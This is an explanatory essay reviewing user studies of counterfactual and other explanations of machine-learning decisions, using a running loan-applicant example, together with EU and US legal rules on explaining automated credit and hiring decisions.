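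An explanation can satisfy people without teaching them anything, so it matters whether an experiment measured participants' satisfaction, their trust in the model, their ability to predict its output, or their success at a task of their own.

### Predicting the model's decisions

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 volunteers to try an app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. In a training phase, participants guessed the app's answer for a series of people, and after each guess they saw the correct answer with an explanation. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A causal explanation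 was that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units, and a control description was only that he was over the limit. In the test phase, participants judged new people without feedback or explanations.

Counterfactuals helped participants predict more accurately than the control descriptions did, but not more accurately than causal explanations did. Participants were nevertheless more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. Both kinds of explanation named the feature that mattered. The counterfactual also gave a value that would have changed the outcome, but this didn't help people predict new cases. One possible reason is that 3 units would put John under the limit only because of his weight, gender and other details, so the figure may be wrong for someone else.

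Participants also understood explanations about categorical features, such as gender, more readily than those about continuous ones, such as weight. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who imagined how an accident could have been avoided rarely changed continuous quantities such as speed. They suggest that an applicant may find it easier to understand that her credit score must go from "bad" to "good" than that it must go from 3.4 to 4.6. A bank with a decision tree could easily use such labels, since every split point divides a feature into two ranges. But if it told Ana only that her income was "low", she would not have the figure of 40 thousand, which she needs to check the decision or plan a new application.

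Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of contrastive explanation, rules and examples, in a simulated app for people with diabetes. As Warren and colleagues summarise the results, the rules helped people identify the feature that had decided the app's advice and made them feel they understood the app better. But neither the rules nor the examples made people better than a control group at predicting what the app would do, and participants tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

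People can also find it hard to work out counterfactuals for themselves. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which participants who had a model's rules predicted its recommendations quickly and accurately, but were slower and less accurate when asked whether a recommendation would change if one input changed. A bank therefore has a reason not to send Ana a printout of its tree and leave her to find the relevant split points.

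### The closest case or a real one

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, tested whether plausible counterfactuals teach people more than close ones. They recruited 100 people online to play a game called the Alien Zoo. Each player fed a group of aliens by choosing amounts of five plants, and the group grew or shrank depending on the meal. In each of six rounds, the player chose two meals and then saw a counterfactual for each one, a different meal that would have led to a better result.

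A decision tree with at most four levels of tests determined the growth. Kuhl and colleagues had trained it on data in which more of plant 2 increased growth only if the meal also contained 1 or 2 units of plant 4 or at least 4 units of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. The study compared the nearest counterfactual according to the tree with a "plausible" counterfactual, which had to be a meal from the training data. The two often differed because the training data left out many possible meals.

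In the study by Kuhl and colleagues, players who saw the closest counterfactuals learned more than players who saw plausible ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought plausible counterfactuals would give players a more accurate idea of the data. A survey after the game found no difference in how the two groups felt about their explanations, so no one could have told from players' opinions which kind taught them more.

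Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual more believable when it is similar to what happened. A simpler explanation may be that the closest counterfactual contains fewer irrelevant changes. Suppose a player chooses plenty of plant 2 but 3 units of plant 4 and none of plant 5. The closest counterfactual might change only plant 4, making the mistake easy to see. The nearest meal in the training data might also change plants 1 and 3, and the player would have to work out that those changes didn't matter.

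The result doesn't show that a bank should ignore plausibility. Players could choose any meal and knew nothing about alien diets beforehand, whereas a loan applicant can't freely choose her income and would notice if a counterfactual described a teenager with 25 years of employment. The experiment also measured how well people learned a system through repeated attempts, but most applicants receive only one explanation.

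*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) reports two experiments that compared counterfactuals with no explanation in this game. In the first, players without explanations learned so little that the researchers ran the second with simpler data, to see whether such players could learn the game at all. According to Kuhl and colleagues, this work showed that the closest counterfactuals were better than no explanation.

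### A single value or a range

The bank can tell Ana that an income of 41 thousand would have been enough, or that any income above 40 thousand would have been enough. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared these two forms of explanation in an online study with 236 people. A random forest estimated the prices of Dutch houses from ten features. One group saw only the estimates, and a second also saw SHAP scores. A third saw *point counterfactuals*, which gave a single set of values that would have lowered the estimate by €50,000. The fourth saw *interval counterfactuals*, which gave a range for each feature, usually spanning 10% of that feature's full range.

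In the first 20 trials, participants saw the forest's estimate and their group's explanation, then guessed the true price. The table shows how each kind of explanation affected the size of their errors, measured roughly in standard deviations. A negative number means smaller errors than in the group without explanations.

| Explanation | Effect on error | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
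| Point counterfactuals | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactuals | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Röber and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. Only intervals were significantly better than no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. The difference between intervals and single values was just 0.041.

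In the next 20 trials, participants guessed both the true price and the forest's estimate before seeing either. No group was significantly better than another at either task. In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the forest or on their own judgement. The interval group chose the forest significantly more often than the control group when participants could see all ten features, but not when the researchers hid three of them.

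Röber and colleagues treat the smaller errors in the first trials as a sign that people understood the model better. People may instead have given more weight to the forest's estimates, which they could see at the time. This would fit the later results, where the interval group relied more on the forest's estimates but couldn't predict them any better. Relying on the forest was sensible in this study because people generally made larger errors on their own. Relying more on a worse model could have done harm, but Röber and colleagues didn't vary the model's accuracy.

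The study gives modest support for telling Ana "above 40" rather than "41". A tree provides such ranges without extra work, because each leaf region is already a set of intervals. However, the ranges in the study were narrow and had both a lower and an upper limit, while "above 40" has no upper limit. The participants were also guessing house prices rather than responding to a decision about themselves.

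### What people ask for

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*, asked people to rate explanations of predictions from decision trees. The basic explanation followed the path through the tree. In their first study, some explanations also covered a reason why the prediction might seem surprising. For example, the tree predicted that a child who already had good childcare would get priority for a nursery place, although only 11% of children with good childcare got priority and 54% went on the waiting list. The explanation included this fact, then added that nearly all such children got priority if their health was average and their parents had challenging jobs.

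Participants generally rated these longer explanations at least as highly as the path alone, and found them especially valuable when the prediction differed from what they expected. This supports Miller's point that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and suggests that an explanation should contrast the prediction with the outcome the person expected.

In the second study, a tree predicted the risk of heart disease. Each participant received a basic explanation and a goal, which was to understand the prediction, change it or keep it. They could then choose from six kinds of follow-up question. For every goal, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. When the goal was to keep a low risk, many people also wanted to know which changes would leave the prediction the same. The leaf region answers that question, unlike a nearest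 counterfactual, because any change that keeps a person inside the region leaves the prediction the same.

These studies measured people's opinions, not whether they could predict the trees' outputs or make better decisions. In another study that Warren and colleagues describe, people seemed to prefer explanations that changed three or four features, although most methods try to change as few as possible. The experiments with objective measures give a bank little reason to follow such preferences if a shorter explanation contains everything the applicant needs.

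### The European right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

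The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

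Turning to credit profiling, the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, says that such information "could in particular be appropriate". In both versions, a national court may accept a counterfactual as one form of explanation, but there is no general requirement for companies to provide one.

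This was still a notable change. In earlier cases described in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors they used, not the reasons for an individual result.

However, a single counterfactual may not satisfy the judgment, because the Court also requires that the person be able to understand which of her data the company used. "Had your income been above 40, you would have been approved" mentions Ana's income but not her debt ratio or years in the job, which the tree also uses. The bank could solve this by adding her other route to approval, a debt ratio of at most 20% and more than 5 years in the job, so that the explanation mentions every feature in the tree.

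The words "actually applied" also make a counterfactual's validity a legal matter. If a bank explains a complex model with a surrogate tree, and the model would still reject an applicant who met the tree's counterfactual, the bank has described a procedure it didn't use.

According to the Court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. That purpose favours letting the search change every feature, including those, such as age, that actionability constraints would hold fixed. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations of how the inputs would have to change helped people notice unfair treatment in individual cases better than other explanations did.

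The Court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. National law may not exclude the right in every case that involves a trade secret. So a bank can't deny Ana an explanation altogether merely because exact counterfactuals reveal its thresholds, although an authority might decide that she should receive less detail.

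### Credit law and the AI Act

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers more credit decisions than the GDPR. The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice interpreted this broadly, including an outside agency's credit score if the lender draws strongly on it. Under the directive, as Górski explains, applicants can ask for an explanation whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and include the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision.

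The directive doesn't specify what "logic" means. Górski argues that the similar wording of the GDPR should guide the directive's interpretation. If courts agree, they could accept counterfactuals under it for the same reasons as in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person another right when someone bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. If the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. But the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring. It could matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after considering a program's score along with other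 evidence.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the regulation does not mention it. Article 86 therefore falls under the Act's general date of application, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives as 2 August 2026.

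Even so, the postponement may leave Article 86 with little effect for now. The rule that defines high-risk systems is in one of the postponed sections. The new regulation also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, these provisions give a job applicant little chance of using Article 86 against a private employer before December 2027, although the article is formally in force.

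The GDPR may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing an application, but not to say what changes would have led to approval. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has long required a lender that refuses an application to provide an adverse-action notice, which must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

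The official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows a lender to name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. The reasons on the regulation's sample form include "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender could therefore tell Ana that her income was insufficient without telling her that £4,000 more would have been enough.

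The commentary suggests several ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she scored furthest below that average. This is similar to a feature attribution that uses barely approved applicants as its baseline, so it likewise wouldn't tell Ben whether changing the main factor alone would be enough. To be more helpful, a lender could add a counterfactual to the reasons the law requires.

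### Explanation and justification

Górski argues that technical explanations, including counterfactuals, are the wrong response to these legal duties. He distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. A judge's mood or intuition may influence a ruling, but the parties expect the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not an account of the judge's brain activity. Similarly, he says, a lender should give an applicant reasons based on the facts of her case, the law and the contract, rather than a report on how its software works. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" to comply formally by giving consumers technical explanations they can't use.

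He is right that a counterfactual doesn't justify a decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn, which can be an accurate explanation even though it is a terrible reason. Ana can't learn from "Had your income been above 40" why the bank should consider income at all, or why it chose 40 instead of 35.

But much of Górski's evidence concerns other kinds of explanation. In the studies he cites, lawyers struggled to interpret the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, for example when software highlighted the passages of a text that had influenced its classification. His other main criticisms are of formulas and weights, which the Court of Justice also considers inadequate on their own. By contrast, in his own example of a counterfactual, an applicant would have got a loan if aged 50 or younger. He accepts that an explanation can reveal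 age discrimination and give the applicant an argument in later legal proceedings.

A justification without an explanation can also mislead. A bank could write Ana a persuasive letter about her income when the model had refused her because of her postcode. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the details of a case and the output of technical explanation tools. He acknowledges that they may state false information as fact, and proposes adding a layer of logical rules to support them. Even a well-reasoned letter could give reasons that had no influence on the decision. Anyone with access to the model can test a counterfactual by running the model on it, but they can't test a justification that way. A company that gives only a justification would also find it hard to meet the Court's requirement to explain what it "actually applied".

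A bank could provide both by telling Ana that an income above 40 thousand would have been enough and defending that threshold with its records. If past borrowers above the threshold repaid far more often than those below it, the bank has a reason to consider income. But if no past borrower had an income between 39 and 41 thousand, those records don't give the bank a good reason to approve someone who earns 40,500 and refuse someone who earns 39,500.
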